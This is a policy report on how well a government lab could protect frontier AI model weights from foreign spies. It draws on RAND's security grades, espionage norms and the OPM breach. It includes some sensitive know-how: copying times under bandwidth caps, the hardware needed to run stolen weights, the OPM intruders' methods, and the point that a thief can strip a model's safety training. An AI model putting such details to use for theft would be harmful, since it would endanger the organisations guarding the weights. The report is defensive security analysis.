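# Protecting a Government Lab's Frontier AI Model Weights from Foreign Espionage

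## What would be stolen, by whom, and how security is graded

The AI model behind a chatbot or software agent consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Training one is expensive, and a thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

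A government that trained its own frontier models to study their risks would hold files that foreign intelligence services want. People argue about whether it would guard them better than companies guard theirs, and most use RAND's 2024 grades for attackers and defences.

### The file and what a thief can do with it

Exfiltration is the copying of data out of a protected system without permission. Its difficulty depends partly on the size of the file. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so the best figure comes from Kimi K3, a near-frontier model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and 1.56 terabytes. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the file is this compact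 because the company stores weights in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they come to 1.4 terabytes before overhead. At sixteen bits each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes.

Closed models may be larger. Alan D. Thompson, who catalogues AI models, reports an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Bojie Li of the company Pine AI inferred this from how many facts the model can recall. The 90% interval is 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, so the estimate is only a guide to the order of magnitude. At four bits per weight, that range implies a file of about 1.6 to 14 terabytes.

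Files of that size fit on a few portable drives. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes over a network connection of one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. If the defenders capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, it would take 144 days. RAND therefore treats the weights' size as an advantage for the defender, though the experts it consulted disagreed sharply about whether such caps work without severely disrupting legitimate use.

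Once a copy of the weights leaks, the owner cannot recall it, because the holder can duplicate it and run it without any connection to its maker. RAND knows of one confirmed leak and one possible leak of models that were near the top of the field at the time, and cites press reports about Meta and Mistral. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on the strongest grade of protection, points out that whoever has the weights can also remove the safety training.

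The thief still needs chips, software and knowledge of the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. None of these would delay a major intelligence service for long. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release note from a project that makes software for running models, recommends eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest way to run Kimi K3. The cloud provider Hyperstack repeats Moonshot's advice to use 64 or more for efficiency, but that matters mainly when serving many users. A stolen closed model would come without ready-made public software, so the thief would have to reconstruct the code. RAND expects that to be feasible because many engineers know the architecture, it is small enough to memorize, and an attacker might infer it from the weights themselves.

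Models like Kimi K3 are free to download, so stealing a lab's weights would mostly save the thief time. In October 2026, *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. A safety lab might also hold unreleased models or versions without safety training, which would have no public substitute.

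### Distillation and research ideas

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which requires only a way to send it questions, with or without permission. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) covers an allegation that China uses distillation for military applications. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

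RAND includes distillation among the ways to obtain a model, but it is better to treat it separately when comparing a government lab with a company. A company that sells access to its model lets outsiders query it, while a lab that serves only its own researchers gives outsiders almost nothing to distil. The lab has this advantage because it has no customers, and a company model kept for internal use would share it.

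Spies could also steal research ideas, the techniques and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work from weights to these ideas. They matter because they let developers get more out of the same computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Ideas are also much harder to contain than weights, which defenders can confine to a few guarded servers. Ideas also exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in a conversation at a party. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal information unintentionally.

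A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated. A stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to train them. A government lab that trained its own models would have to protect both weights and methods, because its staff would need to know how frontier training works. A lab that received finished weights from a company could manage with much less of that knowledge.

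### Government safety labs, and whether any has a frontier model

In this report, a government safety lab is a state-run institution that trains or holds frontier models in order to study and reduce their risks. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that leadership in AI depends on breakthroughs in understanding, testing and securing such models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory that would give the US Department of Commerce its own scientific expertise. Holding the weights gives researchers white-box access, which means they can inspect and alter a model's internal workings. They cannot do this by sending it questions.

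No state lab was publicly known to have trained a frontier model by late 2026, though a secret programme is possible. The American national laboratories come closest in ambition, but they rely on companies. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced a family of models for science, beginning with Genesis-Science-1, but the company Arcee has secured the chips and will do the training (Arcee AI, *Genesis-Science-1*, 2026). According to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*, Arcee's earlier flagship had 400 billion parameters, a seventh of Kimi K3's count. The laboratories also plan to publish the new model's weights, so there will be no secret weights to steal. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that another company will supply models to the same laboratories.

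The three nuclear weapons laboratories trained a model together. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes a prototype trained on data at Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore while each site kept its own data. The prototype was a test of the method and was far from a frontier model. Los Alamos has also held frontier weights, but OpenAI trained them.

Other countries are no further along. State-backed bodies such as AI Singapore and the United Arab Emirates' TII, both covered in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), have built language models below the frontier. South Korea aims higher, with a stated target of competing with leading Chinese open models. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government has earmarked 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), most of it for 10,000 NVIDIA chips. Work will not start until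 2027, and the state may invest through a special purpose company, which would make the resulting lab partly public and partly private.

There is no record of how well state labs protect frontier weights, so any estimate has to come from how governments have protected other secrets and how companies have protected their models.

### RAND's two scales

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to stop attacks in the category with the same number. The categories describe a single operation rather than an organisation, so the same intelligence service can run a cheap OC2 attempt against one target and an OC5 campaign against another.

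| Grade | People, time and budget for one operation | What the attacker starts with | RAND's examples of attackers | Some defences that the matching level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | One person with limited expertise; several days; up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers | Access controls, multifactor login, basic logs |
| OC2 / SL2 | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working opportunistically | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
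| OC3 / SL3 | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. Also a lone insider with far fewer resources | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to the organisation | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers |
| OC4 / SL4 | 100 people from several professions; one year; up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
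| OC5 / SL5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge; several years; up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive US secrets, eight independent layers |

Under RAND's definitions, the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so such attacks are routine for them, but only a handful of OC5 operations. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet attainable and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. A draft SL5 standard has since been published.

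The defences in the table are examples from RAND's benchmarks, which are estimates of the minimum a system would need at each level. Whether an organisation reaches SL4 depends on whether it would actually stop most OC4 operations, not on whether it has every defence listed. Government agencies' experience in protecting top-secret material only partly supports the case for government custody, because that protection is just one entry in the SL5 benchmark. The benchmark also includes requirements for chips, suppliers and software that an ordinary secure building does not meet.

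### How RAND built them, and what they leave out

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts and two specialized in insider threats. From the interviews and published sources, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine groups, from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. The team included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it, if several experts vouched for secret cases of its use, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely.

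The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They reviewed draft scores, objected to those they thought wrong, and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published numbers are therefore rounded summaries of opinion, which RAND describes as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average. Where a vector scored above 1 for some category, the team placed the countermeasures in the matching security level, then adjusted the levels over further rounds of consultation. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a defender who has faced only criminals may never have had to think about them.

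These scales don't give the probability of theft. The scores usually assume an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they are a poor guide to the risk at a hardened lab. They count a step towards the weights as a success even if the thief never gets the file. They also describe a single operation, while a valuable target faces many. If an SL4 lab stopped 95% of OC4 operations, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be about 40%. The 95% figure is only an illustration, because RAND puts no number on "most".

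Measured theft rates would be better, but none exist. Several national security experts interviewed by RAND said that the vast majority of the top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting public cases would understate the danger. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed least on SL4 and SL5, the levels where a state lab most needs an answer. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some held that weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people have access to them, but others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

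The scores are also dated. RAND estimated what was feasible in 2024, and in May 2025 Thiergart cited someone who had used an OpenAI model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux operating system. Although the scales don't forecast losses, they are still useful for ranking defences and for stating precisely which attacker one has in mind and which protections are missing.

### The comparison

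A fair comparison of security at a government lab and a company asks which is more likely to lose the weights of the same model to the same attacker over a given period. The model has to be the same because a lab with a mediocre model might avoid theft only because nobody wants it. Keeping the attacker the same separates the quality of the protection from the effort spies put in, which may change once a state owns the weights.

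The answer settles the policy question only if the government's model replaces the company's. That could happen if a state took over a frontier developer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces how this possibility moved from safety circles into public debate after the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic in early 2026. If *c* is the chance that the weights are stolen from the company and *g* is the chance that they are stolen from the government, then replacing the company's model with the government's makes theft less likely whenever *g* is smaller than *c*.

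A safety lab would more probably add a target, because the company would keep its model and the lab would hold a copy of it or a comparable one of its own. A spy who wants those capabilities would then need to succeed only once, in either place. If the risk of theft is *c* at the company and *g* at the lab, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*), which is never lower than *c*. With a 10% risk at the company and 2% at the lab, again purely for illustration, the total is 11.8%. Building the lab has made a theft more likely, even though the lab's risk is a fifth of the company's. RAND makes the same point about a single organisation, where an additional, less secure copy is a separate way in however good the main defences are.

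## How hard foreign services would try if the state owned the weights

On RAND's scale, OC4 operations are routine for the leading cyber powers, so any frontier developer should expect them. State ownership would matter most if it made a set of weights one of the few targets that justify an OC5 campaign. Several features of a state lab could have that effect, though companies share most of them.

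### Ownership as a signal

A government that builds its own frontier lab shows its rivals that it takes the technology seriously. Rivals have acted on much weaker clues. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, read recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded from this alone that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume research. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography, adds that Soviet intelligence then confirmed the Western project.

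AI companies have already left a gap of that kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. He thought the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped what advanced AI would mean, and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts to steal it. He expected that within a few years China would devote billions of dollars and thousands of people to stealing from American labs, which were all private.

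In 2024, the announcement of a state lab might have alerted China's leaders to the importance of AI. By late 2026 it would have told them much less, because they already considered the technology important enough to negotiate over. That September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

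### One national project

Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, has made the most careful argument that centralisation attracts attack. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) into a single project. The merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. The project would also have more money than any one company, and probably access to the highest grades of government security.

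On the other hand, a single project might provoke more serious attacks, and earlier ones, which would leave less time to build defences. If the government committed large resources, the project could also end up with more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that rivals would want them more. It says it does not know how these effects balance, and it published the piece as a rough research note.

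If better protection halved each operation's chance of success, a rival would need about twice as many operations of the same quality to restore its odds. If the merger only led the rival to redirect operations it was already running against three separate companies, theft would become less likely. The merger could backfire only if the rival added effort or moved from OC4 operations to OC5. A move to OC5 is the greater worry, because a lab that stops nearly all OC4 operations may still have little chance of stopping OC5 ones.

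Forethought also thinks centralisation is more likely to reduce the number of states and groups that get the weights than to reduce China's chance of getting them. Stronger defences deter weaker services first, but China has the skill to keep trying, and a national project might convince Chinese leaders that they are in a race.

Little of this applies to a safety lab that works alongside the companies, because such a lab would not draw all the attacks to itself or reduce the number of systems to defend. The point about timing does apply, because democratic governments usually announce and fund new institutions in public. South Korea publicised its project before work had started. A foreign service could therefore begin cultivating likely recruits and suppliers before the lab has any weights or guards. Aschenbrenner estimated that the infrastructure for securing weights probably takes many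 years to develop, in which case early attackers would face unfinished defences.

Forethought mentions that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, which would give some of the protection without creating a single target. This might not make the companies as secure as a state lab, but it would not give rivals a new reason to attack.

### Other secrets on the same site

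A safety lab would hold more than weights. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, researchers have to try to get that help from it, and their records of successful attempts would help others repeat them. A model that is good at finding software flaws also produces lists of them. Until the software's makers fix those flaws, an intelligence service could exploit them directly, without the chips or engineers it needs to use stolen weights, so some services might value the lists more than the model.

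Companies run tests like these and keep similar records, but a state lab that tested models from several developers would hold the results for all of them at one site, possibly alongside classified information that companies never see.

The theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, shows that a large collection can be worth stealing even when few of its files would justify an espionage campaign on their own. The breach, which came to light in 2015, exposed data on more than 22 million people, including applications for security clearances. That September, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the thieves might be able to identify people working under cover, and called the theft "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years", according to the Senate transcript.

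If a lab keeps its flaw lists and test records on a different network from the weights, or at a different site, a spy who comes for the records will not necessarily get near the weights.

### Suspicion of a military purpose

A rival government may doubt that a state lab studies only safety. The doubt would be reasonable, since research into how well a model can attack computer networks is also useful for attacking them. It would be harder to dispel if the institution hosting the lab also designed nuclear weapons, as Los Alamos does. But an intelligence service trying to learn the lab's purpose would learn more from its plans, budgets and emails than from its weights. Suspicion would therefore lead first to more spying on staff and documents, although an intruder who reached the documents might then go after the weights.

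A foreign government can be suspicious of a model even if a private company owns it. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum on the May 2026 summit, one contributor describes a fear in Beijing that American firms will develop powerful cyber tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese telecom networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed. An official with that fear has a defensive reason to want a company's model. State custody would strengthen that reason if it gave the model to people whose job is to attack networks. It would strengthen it less if the model went to a civilian lab that published most of its findings.

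### Companies are targets already

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on the threats facing the United States 25 years after the September 11th attacks. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said that China and Russia had exploited weaknesses in American counterintelligence (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026). Several witnesses then argued that the targets had changed.

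Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that the White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had ordered for quantum research.

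In the same sentence, Cilluffo said that the secrets of intelligence agencies would always be "of top desire" to foreign adversaries. A state lab with frontier weights could fit both of his descriptions. His testimony is good evidence that spies want what companies have, but not that they would try no harder if the state had it. These were also former officials' judgements rather than counts of attempts.

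The thieves' needs are better evidence that ownership matters little. In written testimony for the same hearing, Seth Jones described Chinese cyber campaigns against companies, universities and government agencies. Jones says in *25 Years After 9/11* that these campaigns help China skip the long research and development phase of new technologies. Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told another House committee that shortages of capital, talent and semiconductors push China towards illegitimate means. A copy of the weights relieves those shortages equally well whether it comes from a company's server or a government's.

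Aschenbrenner's case for government protection also assumes that a private company would face China's full effort. He reports one unnamed security expert's guess that China could probably steal AGI weights from a company if that were its top priority, even after a crash security programme. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10%.

By the same reasoning, a foreign service gains little from stealing a state lab's model that is no better than the best freely downloadable one. It might still want the lab's training methods, or versions the lab had altered for experiments. If South Korea's project only matched the Chinese open models it aims to compete with, Chinese services would have almost no reason to steal its weights.

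When a lab receives its weights from a leading company, its copy is exactly as good as the original, so spies will target whichever of the two is easier to steal from.

### What the norms of espionage allow

Some people expect state ownership to attract more spying because states generally tolerate spying on one another's governments, while the United States has tried to make spying on companies for profit unacceptable. If this unwritten rule restrains foreign services at all, the weights would lose some protection when a company hands them to the state.

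American officials followed the rule after the OPM theft, even though their own government was the victim. In June 2015 Clapper called China the "leading suspect" and said in the same session that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" (Federal News Network, *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*). Michael Hayden, who had run both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, said he would have taken the equivalent Chinese records without asking permission. Wittes (2015), in *Michael Hayden*, quotes him as saying, "This is shame on us for not protecting that kind of information."

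Clapper went further before the Senate Armed Services Committee that September. Senator Joe Manchin asked why the United States did not act against China over fighter aircraft that closely resembled the American F-22 and F-35. Clapper answered that the United States practises cyber espionage too, and should remember the saying about people who live in glass houses. The chairman, John McCain, asked whether that made it okay for China to steal America's most important secrets. Clapper replied that he was saying only that both nations did it, not that it was a good thing. Later in the hearing he classed the OPM theft as espionage rather than an attack.

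The exchange about fighters is closer to the case of model weights than the exchange about personnel files, because it concerned valuable technology. Another witness, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, said China had stolen information from defence contractors, which are private firms, and Clapper treated that as something states do to each other.

Four days before the hearing, Presidents Obama and Xi had announced an understanding on commercial theft. Obama said neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The written version was narrower, barring theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", wording that appears in both Conventus Law (2015) and the Congressional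 Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

The understanding applied only to hacking, so it did not cover an employee whom a foreign service had bribed to smuggle out a drive. Clapper told the senators that he knew of no specific penalties for breaking it and did not believe the two countries had agreed to stop spying on each other. When McCain asked, he said he was not optimistic that the understanding would end Chinese cyberattacks.

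The written test concerns the thief's intent rather than the victim's identity, which produces odd results for model weights. If the Ministry of State Security stole a private American company's weights to plan cyberattacks, the theft would fall outside the understanding. If it stole a state lab's weights so that a Chinese company could build products with them, the understanding would arguably cover the theft.

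*A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief by Segal and Laskai, notes that the understanding might not cover attacks on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, since the attacker could have a national security motive. A frontier model has both uses, so even a private owner would get only partial protection from the understanding.

### How well the restraint held

The security company FireEye counted sixty network compromises in February 2013 by the Chinese groups it tracked, and fewer than ten in May 2016. Segal and Laskai point out that the decline appeared to begin before the understanding, so diplomacy may not explain it. China was reorganising its military hacking units at the time, and more skilled attackers may have become harder to detect.

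Experts disagreed about whether China was keeping to its anti-hacking agreement with the US. In July 2018 James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) said that "most people think it's holding" (Mitchell, *CSIS' Lewis*, 2018). He thought the agreement had largely worked but that the trade war could break it. By November the NSA's Rob Joyce was accusing China of violating it, though he also said that attacks had fallen dramatically, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. The wording was part of the problem. The G20 and several governments had endorsed the norm, but CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) warned that its ambiguities had created a grey zone.

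Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pause to move the work from easily detected military hackers to more careful ones at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept its word while doing so brought diplomatic benefits, then resumed hacking when American tariffs and investment limits left it little to gain from restraint. Either way, the restraint depended on circumstances that no longer hold. Jones's 2026 testimony describes Chinese campaigns against companies as aggressive, and American officials accuse Chinese firms of covertly distilling American models. State ownership would therefore remove a restraint that was already mostly gone.

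A new agreement could restore some of it. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has proposed that Washington and Beijing define red lines on several AI dangers, including model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase of talks.

### Would theft from a state bring stronger retaliation?

Fear of retaliation might make up for the missing norm if states retaliated harder for hacks of their own agencies than for hacks of companies, but the United States did roughly the opposite in 2015. It had charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 over hacks of U.S. Steel, Westinghouse and other companies, but officials thought charges over the hack of the Office of Personnel Management were unlikely. One security official worried that China would respond by indicting NSA staff. Others did not want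 to reveal how they knew that China was responsible. SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game in espionage*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, observed that the administration risked appearing more willing to defend industry's secrets than federal employees.

The White House then appeared to change its mind. The Washington Times (2015) reported on 1 August that the administration would retaliate for the OPM breach but had not decided how. Almost two months later, Senator Kelly Ayotte told Clapper and the other witnesses that she was still "not hearing what we're going to do about it".

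The available penalties were also better suited to commercial thieves than to spies. SBS describes the sanctions order that Obama signed in April 2015 as covering several kinds of harmful hacking, including theft of American companies' trade secrets. The weights would probably count as a company's trade secret if a state lab held a company's model, but it is not obvious that they would if the lab had trained the model itself. In either case, sanctions would hurt a business that sells abroad more than an intelligence service, which has no customers to lose.

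Companies have since lost much of this advantage. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telecom networks, because officials feared the sanctions would jeopardize a trade deal. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) noted that the administration had not publicly responded to any of the past year's Chinese attacks on government agencies. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found after the May 2026 summit that the administration still had not responded proportionally to Salt Typhoon.

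A government might react more strongly to losing a model that it had locked away because it thought the model dangerous. That would deter thieves only if they expected it, and the record gives them little reason to. In 2015, Clapper predicted that the thefts would continue until someone found a way to deter hackers, and he advised focusing more on defence in the meantime (Garamone, 2015, *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue*).

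A state lab could expect the law to deter potential recruits more than foreign hackers, because people inside the country are easier to punish. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, complained in the SBS report that hackers working from China or Russia ran no personal risk, whereas Cold War spies could face arrest or expulsion. An employee who helps a foreign service can still be arrested. Jones cites the 2026 conviction of John Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser who had collaborated with Chinese intelligence.

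### A procedure for rating attacker effort

Analysts can turn these considerations into a rough rating on RAND's scale. Each rating should cover one foreign service and one set of weights, since a model far ahead of Russia's may be only slightly ahead of China's. The thresholds below are judgements.

1. Start with the value of the model. Estimate how many months it is ahead of the best model that the service could use without stealing anything. If it has no lead, expect opportunistic attempts at OC2 or OC3. If it leads by several months, expect OC4. Keep OC5 for a model that the rival government would count among its few top priorities, such as one that could do much of AI research on its own.
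2. Look for cheaper alternatives. Lower the rating by one grade if the service could get most of the same capability by distillation, through computing power abroad, or from a less secure holder of the same weights. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that distillation, overseas computing and loopholes in export controls could bring Chinese labs within a few months of American ones, as Fudan University reports. An unreleased model seldom earns this reduction, because outsiders cannot query it.
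3. Rate the other secrets on the site separately. If a spy who came for them could also reach the weights, use whichever rating is higher.
4. Consider the expected punishment. Lower the rating only if the victim's government has recently and visibly punished similar thefts by the same state. For Chinese hacking of American targets, the record up to 2026 does not justify a reduction.

Applied to China, the procedure gives these results for four holders of American weights:

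| Holder | Value of the model | Cheaper alternatives | Other secrets within reach | Effort to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company selling a frontier model | Several months' lead: OC4 | Distillation: down to OC3 | Unreleased models and research ideas: OC4 | OC4 |
| State lab with a copy of that model | Several months' lead: OC4 | Distillation, or theft from the company: down to OC3 | Test results from several developers: OC4 | OC4 |
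| State lab whose own model is no better than free ones | No lead: OC2 or OC3 | Free download: no higher than OC2 | Unpatched flaws: OC4. None: no change | OC4 or OC2 |
| National project with an unreleased model far ahead of all others | Top national priority: OC5 | None | No change | OC5 |

A company with the national project's model would also be rated OC5. The state lab with no lead can lower its rating from OC4 to OC2 by moving its list of flaws elsewhere, without changing who owns the model. If ownership has an effect of its own, it occurs at the first step, by changing how a rival government ranks the model among its priorities. Outsiders cannot observe that ranking, so a planner who cannot decide between two ratings for a state lab should assume the higher one.

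## What hacks of civilian agencies show

Whether a state lab could withstand OC4 operations would depend on what kind of government body it was. American civilian agencies keep much of their sensitive data on unclassified networks, which contractors and software suppliers can often access. A lab founded without special secrecy rules would probably store its sensitive data that way too.

The best-documented attack on a civilian agency is the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which American intelligence officials regarded as ordinary espionage. OPM ran background investigations on people who needed clearance to see secret information. The fullest account is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee.

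### How the intruders worked

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the earliest known breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to July 2012, based on malware that investigators found only in 2015. Committee staff called the intruders Hacker X1 and Hacker X2. OPM learned of the problem on 20 March 2014, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warned it that data was leaving its network. The suspicious traffic ran between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m., according to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*.

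With help from the FBI and the NSA, OPM watched Hacker X1 for two months to learn how the intruder operated. During this time, X1 copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness told the committee that these documents might include account names, machine names and network addresses.

On 7 May 2014, Hacker X2 logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations, and installed malware and a backdoor. OPM did not notice. It was preparing to expel X1, whom its staff had seen loading keystroke-recording software onto database administrators' workstations. On 27 May, in an operation it called the "Big Bang", OPM reset administrators' accounts and took compromised machines offline. It believed it had solved the problem, but X2 was still in the network.

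X2 copied the background files from 3 July into August, according to an official chronology that a source described to the trade magazine FCW (*The OPM breach details you haven't seen*, 2015). In October the intruder moved to an Interior Department data centre where OPM kept its personnel records, and on 15 December copied the records of 4.2 million current and former employees. Fingerprints were stolen around 26 March 2015.

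On 15 April 2015, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) reported suspicious traffic to a web address, opmsecurity.org, after a contractor on its security team flagged it. The attackers had registered the address under a false name. By then they had background files on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them. These totals come from *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

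Hacker X2 had been inside the agency's network for 343 days. In that time, an intruder with access to a lab's weights could copy a file the size of Kimi K3 twice, even over a connection capped at one megabit per second. A cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if someone notices the copying before it finishes.

### Warnings, passwords and missing logs

OPM's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, had warned since at least 2005 that its systems were highly vulnerable, according to SecurityWeek's *Leadership, Not Technology, Blamed for Huge OPM Breach*. Federal systems need a formal security authorisation before they may operate. *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (Esser, 2015), testimony by the official in charge of the watchdog's audits, reports that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid one in the 2014 fiscal year. Two of the 11 belonged to the office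 responsible for background investigations, and two others hosted more than 65% of all the systems OPM operated. The inspector general recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but OPM shut down none of them.

OPM was also slow to adopt two-factor login, which requires a password and something else, usually a smart card at federal agencies. The White House budget office had ordered all agencies to use it by October 2011, nine months before the earliest traces of the intrusion. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) cites the Republican staff's figure that 99% of users needed only a password to access OPM's networks.

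Esser testified that over 95% of OPM's workstations required a card by September 2014. This seems to conflict with the earlier figure, but the two measure different things and may refer to different dates. Esser added that none of OPM's 47 major applications required a card, so requiring one at workstations did little to stop someone who had already got onto the network another way.

The Republican staff listed among their key findings that the breach was preventable. In the body of the report, they wrote more cautiously that basic controls and faster deployment of newer tools could have delayed the theft, potentially prevented it, or reduced the damage. The cautious version fits the dates better, because OPM had only 48 days between the first warning and Hacker X2's arrival, and a second login factor helps much less once an intruder has installed a back door. To keep X2 out, OPM would have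 had to obey the old order on time or fix years of neglect in seven weeks.

OPM had a chance to find X2 sooner. Its head of security operations recommended a detection tool from the company Cylance after the March 2014 warning, but OPM did not deploy it until April 2015. An engineer told the committee that the tool raised many alerts once it was deployed.

Because OPM kept poor logs, nobody knows everything the attackers took. The agency started recording traffic in and out of its main background-investigation system only in March 2014. A committee staff member told Nextgov that this left about 17 months for which the government will probably never know what data the intruders touched. Copying leaves the original in place, so a lab with logs like OPM's might never learn that someone had stolen its weights.

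### What the Democrats disputed

Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support the report. In House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), he objected that the report neglected private contractors, from whom the attackers had taken credentials and data about federal employees. He also considered its criticism of Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, unfair. He said OPM had caught the intruders with tools she had deployed, after the intelligence agencies and everyone else had missed them.

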